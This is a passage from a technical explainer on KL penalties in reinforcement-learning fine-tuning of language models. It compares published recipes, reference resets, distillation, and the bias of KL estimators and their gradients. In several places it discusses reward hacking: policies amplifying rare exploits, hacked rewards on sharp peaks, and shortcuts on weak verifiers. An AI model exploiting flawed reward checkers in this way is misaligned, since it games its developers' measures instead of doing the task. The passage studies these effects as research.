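They also pointed out that PPO discourages movement away from a recent policy, which greatly slows divergence from the starting model. They did not know why this indirect effect appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. This favors small steps, but slowing the drift does not limit its total. The researchers added the condition that the implementation be well tuned. Lambert adds that RL on the policy's own samples tends to favor solutions close to the starting model.

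Published recipes differ in how they keep steps small. DAPO combines a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with 16 gradient updates per batch, so by the last update the policy has moved some way from the one that generated the responses. Its developers also loosened the clip. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token sampled at 0.01 stops improving the objective at 0.012. For a token sampled at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which a probability can't reach. The team considered this a restriction on exploration and raised the upper range to 0.28, which moves the first limit to 0.0128. The recipe therefore relaxed two controls on drift.

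*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B models trained with DAPO at each of these upper limits. It measures how far RL shifted their token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. On two years of problems from AIME, a US high-school math competition, fewer tokens shifted noticeably under the tighter limit, but those that did shifted further. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether tightening the clip reduced the total drift.

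### How the recipes changed

In the notation used earlier, the DAPO objective is

$$
J_{\mathrm{DAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i} n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,A_i\big)\right],
$$

where each group must contain at least one right and one wrong answer. The KL term is gone, and every token in the group has equal weight, so long responses count for more than they do in GRPO.

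Without the penalty, groups with uniform rewards no longer affect the update, so DAPO could discard them and sample replacements until the batch was full. This step, called dynamic sampling, produced the largest single gain in the paper's results.

Other teams soon adopted the recipe. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models on very long outputs, also removes the KL term, "Following DAPO". Because teams borrow from each other in this way, a count of recipes without the penalty overstates how many teams tested the choice.

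The GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty from IcePop, a variant of GRPO that handles mismatches between the training and inference engines. The β in their report, set to 2, limits how much mismatch the method accepts and is not a KL weight. If the two engines' probabilities for a token differ by more than a factor of 2, the token contributes nothing to the update.

This reasoning stage used groups of 32 responses and a batch size of 32, and the team describes it as entirely on-policy. If that means one gradient step per batch, the stated clip range has no effect and only the learning rate still limits drift. The team's description of the stage does not give the learning rate.

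The tasks covered mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. The team chose mathematics and science problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could solve. They report stable gains in all four areas. However, some of the binary rewards came from judge models rather than programs. A judge model can lose accuracy on unfamiliar text, as a reward model can, so the argument about checkers supports this recipe less than it supports DAPO.

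The objective for GLM-5's later agent training has no KL term either. Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 also omit it. However, the GLM-5 team ended post-training with a distillation stage to recover skills lost in earlier stages.

The table compares these recipes with *DeepSeekMath*, which kept the penalty. "Not given" means the team's description of that training stage omits the setting.

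| Recipe | β | Learning rate | Clip range for the ratio | Updates per batch | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | $10^{-6}$ | No effect if the update is one gradient step | 1 | Reward model |
| *DAPO* | 0 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.8 to 1.28 | 16 | Answer match, with a penalty for excess length |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning | 0 | Not given | 0.8 to 1.28 | "Entirely on-policy"; number not given | Right or wrong, from judge models or evaluation systems |
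| *GLM-5*, agents | 0 | Not given | Drops tokens outside a range; values not given | Not given | Outcomes in verifiable environments |
| Ivison and colleagues | 0 | $10^{-6}$ | None; drops tokens by estimated divergence, threshold 0.1 | Not given; responses up to 4 steps old | Task verifiers, some with graded scores |

Where the teams that dropped the penalty report a learning rate, it is the same one *DeepSeekMath* used with the penalty, so they did not compensate by taking smaller steps. They did change other parts of the algorithm, such as which tokens and groups count toward the update.

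### Comparisons with and without the penalty

A good test would train the same model on the same tasks, with and without the penalty, and score both versions on something the reward did not measure. Few of these teams report one. The DAPO team added its techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
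| Ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raising the upper clip | 38% |
| Penalizing excess length gradually | 41% |
| Weighting all tokens equally | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% |

DeepSeek's earlier run on the same base model reached 47% with twice as many training steps. The full recipe clearly works, but no row shows the effect of removing the KL penalty alone, which may be large or close to zero.

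*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that removing the penalty could easily lead to training collapse, and that a β as small as 0.0001 prevented it. The researchers suggested that the nature of visual-spatial problems might be responsible. This result is a reason not to treat β = 0 as a safe default for every task with a checkable answer.

This result is hard to explain with the standard theory of the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.0001, the optimum can lie up to 10,000 nats per response from the starting model, so the penalty hardly changes which policy is best. If such a small term prevented collapse, it more likely did so by changing individual updates, perhaps by supplying a gradient when every response in a group earned the same reward. That would support keeping a tiny penalty for stability, even when the checker is reliable enough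 that the reward doesn't need correcting.

The TMax project offers the most relevant comparison for agents. Lambert, one of the project's authors, reports in a lecture that the penalty made the collapse milder but lowered the reward. He doesn't give the value of β used for the penalty, or any curves or scores for the two versions. The final value of β was zero, according to both the paper's list of hyperparameters and the Allen Institute for AI's model card for *tmax 9b*.

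Without those numbers, nobody outside the project can judge whether the trade was good. A slightly lower reward might be acceptable if it keeps the run from collapsing. The lost reward may also have mattered less than it seems, because many of the original tasks had weak verifiers. If the team ran the comparison on those tasks, some of the extra reward without the penalty could have come from shortcuts. Scores for both versions on a separate benchmark would help settle this.

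The team had other ways to prevent collapse. Its runs often failed after about 300 steps, and the paper credits three changes with making them more stable:

- The team computed the model's final layer at higher precision, which reduced the mismatch between the training and inference engines.
- They used larger groups. In early experiments, groups of 32 responses collapsed less than groups of 8, with the total batch size held constant.
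- They made the sandboxes in which the agents worked more reliable. Ivison and colleagues found, to their surprise, that this could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000.

They also benefited from stopping early. According to the model card, the released checkpoint comes from step 200 of a planned 500, because that version scored best on Terminal-Bench Lite. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a separate benchmark also limits drift, and unlike a KL threshold, the score measures something developers want.

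None of the three changes keeps the policy close to the starting model. According to Lambert, the main failure in agent training is a growing gap between the policy and the version of it that generated the responses. Instabilities did not appear when the agent took fewer than 5 turns and became more common beyond 10. The GLM-5 team saw something similar with an attention mechanism that selects the most relevant earlier tokens. When the selection routine could give different results on the same input, performance fell drastically within a few steps, and a deterministic routine fixed the problem. If these diagnoses are right, a penalty toward the starting model limits the wrong distance, which would explain why it made the collapse in TMax milder but did not prevent it.

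## The case for anchoring to something other than the starting model

The third view is that a policy needs an anchor, but that the starting model should not be a permanent one. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference discourages useful and harmful changes alike, and the penalty grows as the policy learns.

Consider again a checker that awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After subtracting the KL penalty, the remaining gap in reward between right and wrong answers is

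$$
1-\beta\Delta,\qquad
\Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi(\text{wrong})}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{right})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{wrong})} ,
$$

where Δ is the shift in log-odds since the start of the run. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time and β = 0.5. The gap is 1 at first, but by the time the policy is right half the time, it has shrunk to 0.31. At 65% it reaches zero and learning stops, although the checker still prefers right answers. A smaller β would raise that ceiling, but it would also weaken the penalty from the first step.

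*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) calls this static pull the fundamental limitation of KL regularization. It proposes having the reference model make minimal corrections to the policy's outputs, so that the constraint tightens when the outputs degrade and relaxes when they improve. Most proposals are simpler and move the reference.

### How a reference reset works

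Training with reference resets goes as follows:

1. Copy the starting model to serve as the reference, and train the policy with a KL penalty toward it.
2. After a set number of steps, or when progress stalls, overwrite the reference with the policy's current weights.
3. Continue training. The policy has not changed, but its divergence from the new reference is zero, so the full gap in reward is back.
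4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the run.

At each reset, some teams also clear the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that influence the size and direction of the next update.

Two earlier methods also use resets. Elastic Reset (2023) resets the policy instead of the reference, periodically replacing the policy's weights with a running average of its recent weights. TR-DPO (2025) applies the reference reset described above to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

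### What repeated resets add up to

In the ideal case, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. If training reaches the optimum in every round, round $k$ tilts the previous policy by the reward:

$$
\pi_k(y)\propto \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.
$$

Substituting the same formula for $\pi_{k-1}$, then for $\pi_{k-2}$, and so on back to the starting model $\pi_0$ gives, after $i$ rounds,

$$
\pi_i(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/i)} .
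$$

After i rounds, the policy is the optimum of a single run with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i. In the example above, the policy is right 65% of the time after one round, 93% after two and 99.98% after five. A single run at β = 0.1 would also end at 99.98%.

The formula also shows that resetting the reference removes the fixed limit on total drift. With a fixed reference, β = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum can be at most 2 nats from the starting model. With resets, that limit grows by 2 nats each round. If the starting model would produce an exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while every other response earns 0, its probability is above 99% after ten rounds. The penalty limits only the drift within each round, so developers have to limit the total in some other way.

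In theory, resetting the reference model after each round of training preserves one benefit of a fixed reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so if the starting model was three times as likely to produce a readable solution as a garbled one, that ratio would persist. In practice, training never reaches the exact optimum, and each reset makes any accidental change part of the new reference.

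### Testing the equivalence on summaries

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and then tested whether it holds in practice. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR task), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The gold model labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, which they used to train a smaller reward model that supplied the reward during RL. They also used the gold model to evaluate the finished policies.

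They compared GRPO using a fixed reference with GRPO using a reference reset every 200 steps, tuning β separately for each. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with the fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
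|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference raised the win rates of three of the four models by 8 to 16 points. It made no real difference to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which already did well with the fixed reference. The table gives no margins of error for the win rates, so small differences mean little, but those three gains are large.

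If resets only weakened the penalty, lowering β should work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by comparing a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which are equivalent after five rounds according to the formula. Around then, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as predicted, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. They also tried keeping the starting model as the reference and lowering β to β/i in round $i$. This schedule beat a constant β but did not match resets.

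The equivalence therefore describes the proxy reward fairly well but not the difference in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The path the policy takes seems to matter too, because for Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched resets when gold score was plotted against KL from the starting model.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the reward around the policy. They argue that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the weights would lower the reward a lot. In the Pythia 1B run, the gradient spiked after each reset and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, the peak became flatter, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current summaries. On this account, continuing a round after the reward stalls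 moves the policy to a region where the reward model is more reliable, and the next round starts from there. Longer rounds did tend to give better results, though they took more steps.

This is still a hypothesis. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The proof also does not rule out training settling in a region where the reward is flat but wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. They suggest a simpler explanation, that the schedule fell short because weakening the penalty toward the starting model, unlike a reset, does not keep the policy near the good region it has just found. Resets also do not always help. In tests on a broader set of instructions, they did about as well as a fixed penalty for two of three model sizes and worse for the third.

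### Whether a fixed anchor keeps good answers within reach

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, make a different argument for resets, based on coverage, that applies even if the reward is perfect. They measure coverage by the average number of samples a policy needs to produce an optimal response. A policy that produces one 20% of the time needs five samples on average. RL depends on coverage because it can reinforce only the responses that the policy samples.

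Coverage can get worse even as reward improves. Suppose a simple model has one adjustable score per response. It gives an excellent response with probability 0.2 and reward 1, and a good one with probability 0.6 and reward 0.9. The remaining probability is spread over many poor responses with reward 0. The excellent and good responses both have rewards above the average of 0.74, so the gradient raises both scores. But it raises the good response's score faster because that response comes up three times as often. A small step then makes the good response more likely and the excellent one slightly less likely, even though average reward rises.

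Huang and colleagues prove that this loss of coverage can be extreme. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples on average to find the best response. Plain policy-gradient training then makes that response exponentially rare, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, whatever its strength. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls back noticeably only after most of the coverage is gone.

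Their remedy combines resets with a strong penalty. The penalty keeps each round close to a policy that still samples good responses, and the resets let the policy reach the optimum over many rounds. They prove that this works when training only a linear layer on top of frozen features, a much simpler setting than updating a whole network. The failure is also a worst case on a single constructed prompt, so it shows that a fixed anchor can fail but not how often that happens in real training.

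Some evidence from language models points the same way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty of 0.001. The two versions scored about the same at pass@1, but the penalized one did much worse at pass@128, so the penalty had not preserved the model's ability to find rarer correct solutions.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

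ProRL (2025), NVIDIA's method for prolonged RL, brought resets to reasoning models. NVIDIA's technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a recipe of this kind. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and trained it on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They argue that the case for dropping the KL penalty often applies to models without supervised fine-tuning, which have less worth preserving.

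The recipe uses β = 0.0001, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, a clip range of 0.8 to 1.4 and four gradient updates per batch. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours over eight successive runs. The team reset the reference and the optimizer when validation scores fell or stopped improving. For example, scores became unstable near the end of the first run, and extending that run led to a sharp drop on competitive programming problems. Scores rose again after a reset with otherwise identical settings.

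By the end of training, the model had improved on the starting model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong tags. The math and coding figures are for pass@1, so they do not show whether training let the model solve problems that the starting model would miss even in many attempts.

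NVIDIA says it resets the reference because the KL term increasingly dominates the loss as training goes on. At β = 0.0001, the penalty on a response reaches 0.1 reward units only when the divergence reaches 1,000 nats. That is possible over a response of 8,000 tokens, but clearing the optimizer, which happened at every reset, could also explain why the resets helped. The team did not report a run that changed only the reference, and later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt and the length limit. The recipe works, but it is unclear how much the moving reference contributed. NVIDIA's penalty is also much weaker than the one Huang and colleagues recommend between resets.

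*ARMOR* (2026), which stabilizes RL with samples from an anchor policy, compares replacing the anchor with keeping it fixed more directly. Performance peaked higher when the anchor was replaced every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it was never replaced. The researchers also started the method from two checkpoints of the same run, one at its peak and one after performance had dropped. Training improved both, but the peak checkpoint led to a markedly better final model. This suggests that resetting the reference too late is risky, because the reset copies the damage into it.

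The starting model is an especially poor anchor when training aims to replace its usual behavior. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually trains a model to reason in another language. Near the end, when almost all of the reasoning must be in the new language, the method resets the reference model and applies a KL penalty. Performance fell substantially when both steps were removed together, but this test does not show how much each one contributed.

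DeepSeek appears to have reset the reference model at a larger scale. Huang and colleagues list the training of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, among recipes that do this.

### Penalizing distance from the previous policy

If developers reset the reference before every batch, it becomes the policy that generated the responses. Moonshot AI's Kimi models use a penalty of this kind. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the team adopted the algorithm from the earlier Kimi K1.5. For each prompt $x$, the previous policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ generates $K$ responses, and training minimizes

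$$
L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right],
$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss on a response is zero when the logarithm of its probability ratio equals $(r_i-\bar r)/\tau$. With τ = 0.5, a response that beats the group mean by 0.25 should therefore become $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ times as likely. This is the reward tilt from the theory of the KL penalty, with the previous policy in place of the starting model.

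Writing $\ell_i$ for the log-ratio, the direction of the update for one response is, up to a constant factor,

$$
(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\ell_i-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla\ell_i^{2}.
$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second penalizes movement away from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ in either direction. When two policies are close, half the average squared log-ratio is approximately their KL divergence, so calling the second term a KL-type penalty is reasonable.

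Ackermann and colleagues count Kimi K2 among the models that kept a KL penalty, while Lambert reports that the recipes from K2 to K3 omit it. These accounts of K2 can be reconciled because its objective penalizes divergence from the previous policy but not from the starting model. The same is true of the objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which applies the squared log-ratio to individual tokens and adds a rule that ignores tokens too far from the sampling policy. Lambert's account also includes K3, which the K2 and K2.5 reports do not cover.

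Such a penalty does little to limit total drift. By the β/i formula, if every round used the same prompts and reached its optimum, a thousand rounds at strength τ would produce the same model as a single run at τ/1000. Like clipping, the penalty does nothing when each batch of fresh responses gets a single gradient step. Kimi K2's training does use some older text, though, because it pauses very long responses and finishes them in the next iteration.

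Huang and colleagues interpret the Kimi objective as resetting the reference at every iteration, and they prove guarantees for simplified versions of it. These guarantees support the objective as an efficient way to learn from a reward, but they don't cover abilities that the reward does not measure. To keep the model from forgetting those abilities, the Kimi K2 team added a supervised loss on hand-selected examples to the RL objective.

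### Restoring skills afterwards

Another option is to let the policy drift during RL and recover lost skills later. The *GLM-5* team ran RL in three stages, on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks. Each stage optimizes for something different, so it can erode what the model learned before. To counter this, the team used what they call on-policy cross-stage distillation, in which checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers.

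In on-policy distillation, the current policy writes the responses and a teacher model evaluates every token. The usual advantage for token $t$ is

$$
A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}).
$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.1, the advantage is +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the two probabilities are swapped, the advantage is −1.39. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this advantage equals the negative KL divergence of the policy from the teacher. This kind of distillation therefore resembles training on the KL penalty alone, with the teacher as the reference.

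This method differs from a penalty toward the starting model in its choice of teacher. A checkpoint from the end of reasoning training has skills that the starting model lacked, so it is a better guide to what later stages should preserve. Distilling after the RL stages also avoids slowing them. But distillation also transfers the teacher's faults, including any exploit it learned during its own stage, and directly restores only behavior that comes up on the prompts chosen for distillation.

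## Does the penalty, as implemented, do what the theory says?

The theory of the KL penalty assumes that training subtracts the true divergence from the reward and follows the true gradient. In practice, software estimates the divergence from samples and computes a gradient from that estimate. Many implementations compute this gradient incorrectly, so some experiments reported as using a KL penalty tested a different penalty from the one in the theory, or none at all.

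### Estimating the divergence

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute it. Software instead averages some quantity over responses that the policy has sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely cited blog post, compared three such quantities. For a sampled token $y$, let $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. Then

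$$
k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u .
$$

$k_1$ is the log-ratio in the definition of KL divergence, so its average over the policy's samples is correct. But it varies a lot from sample to sample, and it is negative whenever the reference model gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does. $k_2$ squares the log-ratio, which removes the negative values but introduces some bias. $k_3$ adds $u-1$ to $k_1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Because $u-1$ averages zero over the policy's samples, the mean stays correct while much of the variation cancels.

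In the earlier yes/no example, the starting model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the policy answers "yes" with probability 0.8, and the true divergence is 0.193 nats. A single sample gives:

| Estimator | Value if "yes" | Value if "no" | Mean | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.307 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | −0.020 | 0.015 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.038 |

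Here $k_3$ has no bias and about an eighth of the variance of $k_1$. Schulman found a similar pattern with pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At a divergence of 0.5, $k_2$ had a bias of 25%. $k_3$ is a good choice for measuring drift, and GRPO also uses it for the penalty.

### A good estimate can give a wrong gradient

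The policy's weights affect the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways. They change the value of $k$ on each sample, and they change which samples come up. By the product rule,

$$
\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta].
$$

If a program adds the KL estimate $k$ to the loss and differentiates it, it computes only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$. If it instead subtracts $k$ from the reward, it treats $k$ as a fixed number and computes only $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that open-source projects and published pseudocode, including GRPO's, often differentiate the estimate and so leave out part of the gradient.

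The consequences depend on the estimator:

- **$k_1$ in the loss.** The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The penalty has no effect on average at any β and only adds noise.
- **$k_1$ in the reward.** The gradient is $\mathbb{E}[\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which is the true gradient of the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues wrote their penalty this way.
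- **$k_2$ in the loss.** Differentiating the square gives the same expression, so the estimator with the biased value has the right gradient.
- **$k_3$ in the loss.** The gradient averages $-\mathbb{E}[u\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. Multiplying by $u$ turns an average over the policy's samples into one over the reference model's, so this is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped.
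- **$k_3$ in the reward.** What remains is the true gradient minus the swapped one.

The next table gives the gradient with respect to the log-odds of "yes" in the same example. A positive number means the penalty pushes the policy back toward 50/50.

| Penalty | Gradient | What it minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward, or $k_2$ in the loss | 0.222 | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as intended |
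| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Nothing |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.300 | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.078 | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. "No" has become less likely than it was at the start, so it has the larger $k_3$ when it is sampled, and the lower reward makes it rarer still. Nothing stops this process, because the swapped divergence grows without limit as the probability of "no" approaches zero.

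### What GRPO's penalty restrains

GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, which does pull the policy toward the reference model but changes the optimum. Most papers call the swapped divergence the forward KL (Tang and Munos call it the reverse). It averages over what the reference model would write, so it heavily penalizes a policy for abandoning those responses and cares much less about new ones. Tang and Munos give its optimum as

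$$
\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},
$$

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies this to a behavior that earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, alongside the reward-tilted optimum of the intended penalty.

| Probability in the starting model | β | Intended optimum | Optimum with $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
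| 0.2 | 0.04 | above 0.9999 | 0.97 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 7 in a million | 0.50 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

The two penalties have similar effects on common behavior but different effects on very rare behavior. A strong penalty of the intended kind keeps a one-in-a-million exploit rare, whereas the forward KL lets the exploit's probability rise to one half. However, the forward KL preserves more of the starting model's other responses. These figures treat the whole response as a single choice, but GRPO applies $k_3$ to each token, so they indicate the direction of the error better than its size.

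Working token by token introduces another error. An early token affects how far the rest of the response strays, but a token-level loss charges each token only for its own divergence. The full gradient charges token $t$ for everything from that point on:

$$
\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s\mid y_{<s})}\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}).
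$$

Even $k_2$ in the loss leaves out the later terms. Putting $k_1$ in the reward includes them, as long as the program sums the penalty over the response.

To test how much this matters, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems with β = 0.001. Using $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL as the correct token-level gradient. They suggest the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference model. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss made little progress. Correcting for later tokens helped further. The choice of estimator should therefore matter most in long runs that move far from the starting model, though Tang and Munos did not test such a run with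 rewards.

### The missing importance weight

The derivations so far assume that the current policy wrote the responses. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that $k_3$ is unbiased only under this assumption, which no longer holds once GRPO has taken its first gradient step on a batch. Suppose the policy in the example answered "yes" with probability 0.7 when it wrote the batch. $k_3$ then averages 0.242 over those samples, about 25% above the true divergence of 0.193.

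Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, pointed out that GRPO's penalty omits the importance weight $w=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)$. This weight increases a token's contribution if the token has become more likely since the batch was sampled, and reduces it if the token has become less likely. In this example, the weight is 1.14 for "yes" and 0.67 for "no", and the weighted average is again 0.193. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the same correction.

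The weight also repairs the gradient, because $w$ depends on the current policy too:

$$
\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,k_3\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta+w\,(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta
= w\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta .
$$

This is the true gradient for a single token, even on a fresh batch, where $w$ equals 1 but its derivative is not zero. A program that treats $w$ as a constant computes the right value but still follows the gradient of the forward KL.

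DeepSeek also worried about the size of the updates. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.001, then $u=100$, and plain $k_3$ multiplies that token's gradient by 99. If the token had a probability of 0.01 when it was sampled, the corrected estimator multiplies the gradient by only $0.1\times4.6=0.46$. According to DeepSeek, the large factors make updates noisy, and the noise builds up until it lowers sample quality and destabilizes training.

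The correction is incomplete because it reweights each token but not the text before it, which also came from the older policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000, so a few responses could dominate the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Regularized Policy Gradient, beat DAPO by up to 6 points on AIME problems. But it also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training, so the weight may account for little of that gain.

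Another fix uses $k_3$ for the penalty's value but $k_2$ for its gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls this combination "k3+" and notes that the gradient of $k_2$ is also biased when the samples come from an older version of the policy. Users of verl, a popular training library, can select the combination by adding a plus sign to the estimator's name, according to its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.

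### "A Comedy of Estimators"

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset of competition problems, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, five responses per prompt and one update per batch. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for each version of the penalty.

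| Penalty | Result with fresh responses |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Unstable at some β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Stable |

These results match the derivations well. When training with $k_1$ in the loss was stable, the model scored about the same as one trained with no penalty. With four updates per batch, training with $k_1$ in the loss collapsed at every β.

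The stability of $k_3$ in the loss may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that training diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, was severely unstable with $k_3$, with gradient spikes, but stayed stable with $k_2$.

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions on two math benchmarks and on three college science subjects that were not part of the training. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B were:

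| Benchmark | Before RL | $k_1$ in reward, β = 0.05 | $k_3$ in loss, β = 0.05 | $k_1$ in reward, β = 0.1 | $k_3$ in loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.0% | 64.0% | 61.3% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| MATH² | 22.6% | 36.4% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 32.0% |
| Physics | 28.2% | 50.8% | 42.9% | 41.9% | 35.0% |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 43.1% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 28.6% |
| Biology | 39.8% | 64.7% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 42.5% |

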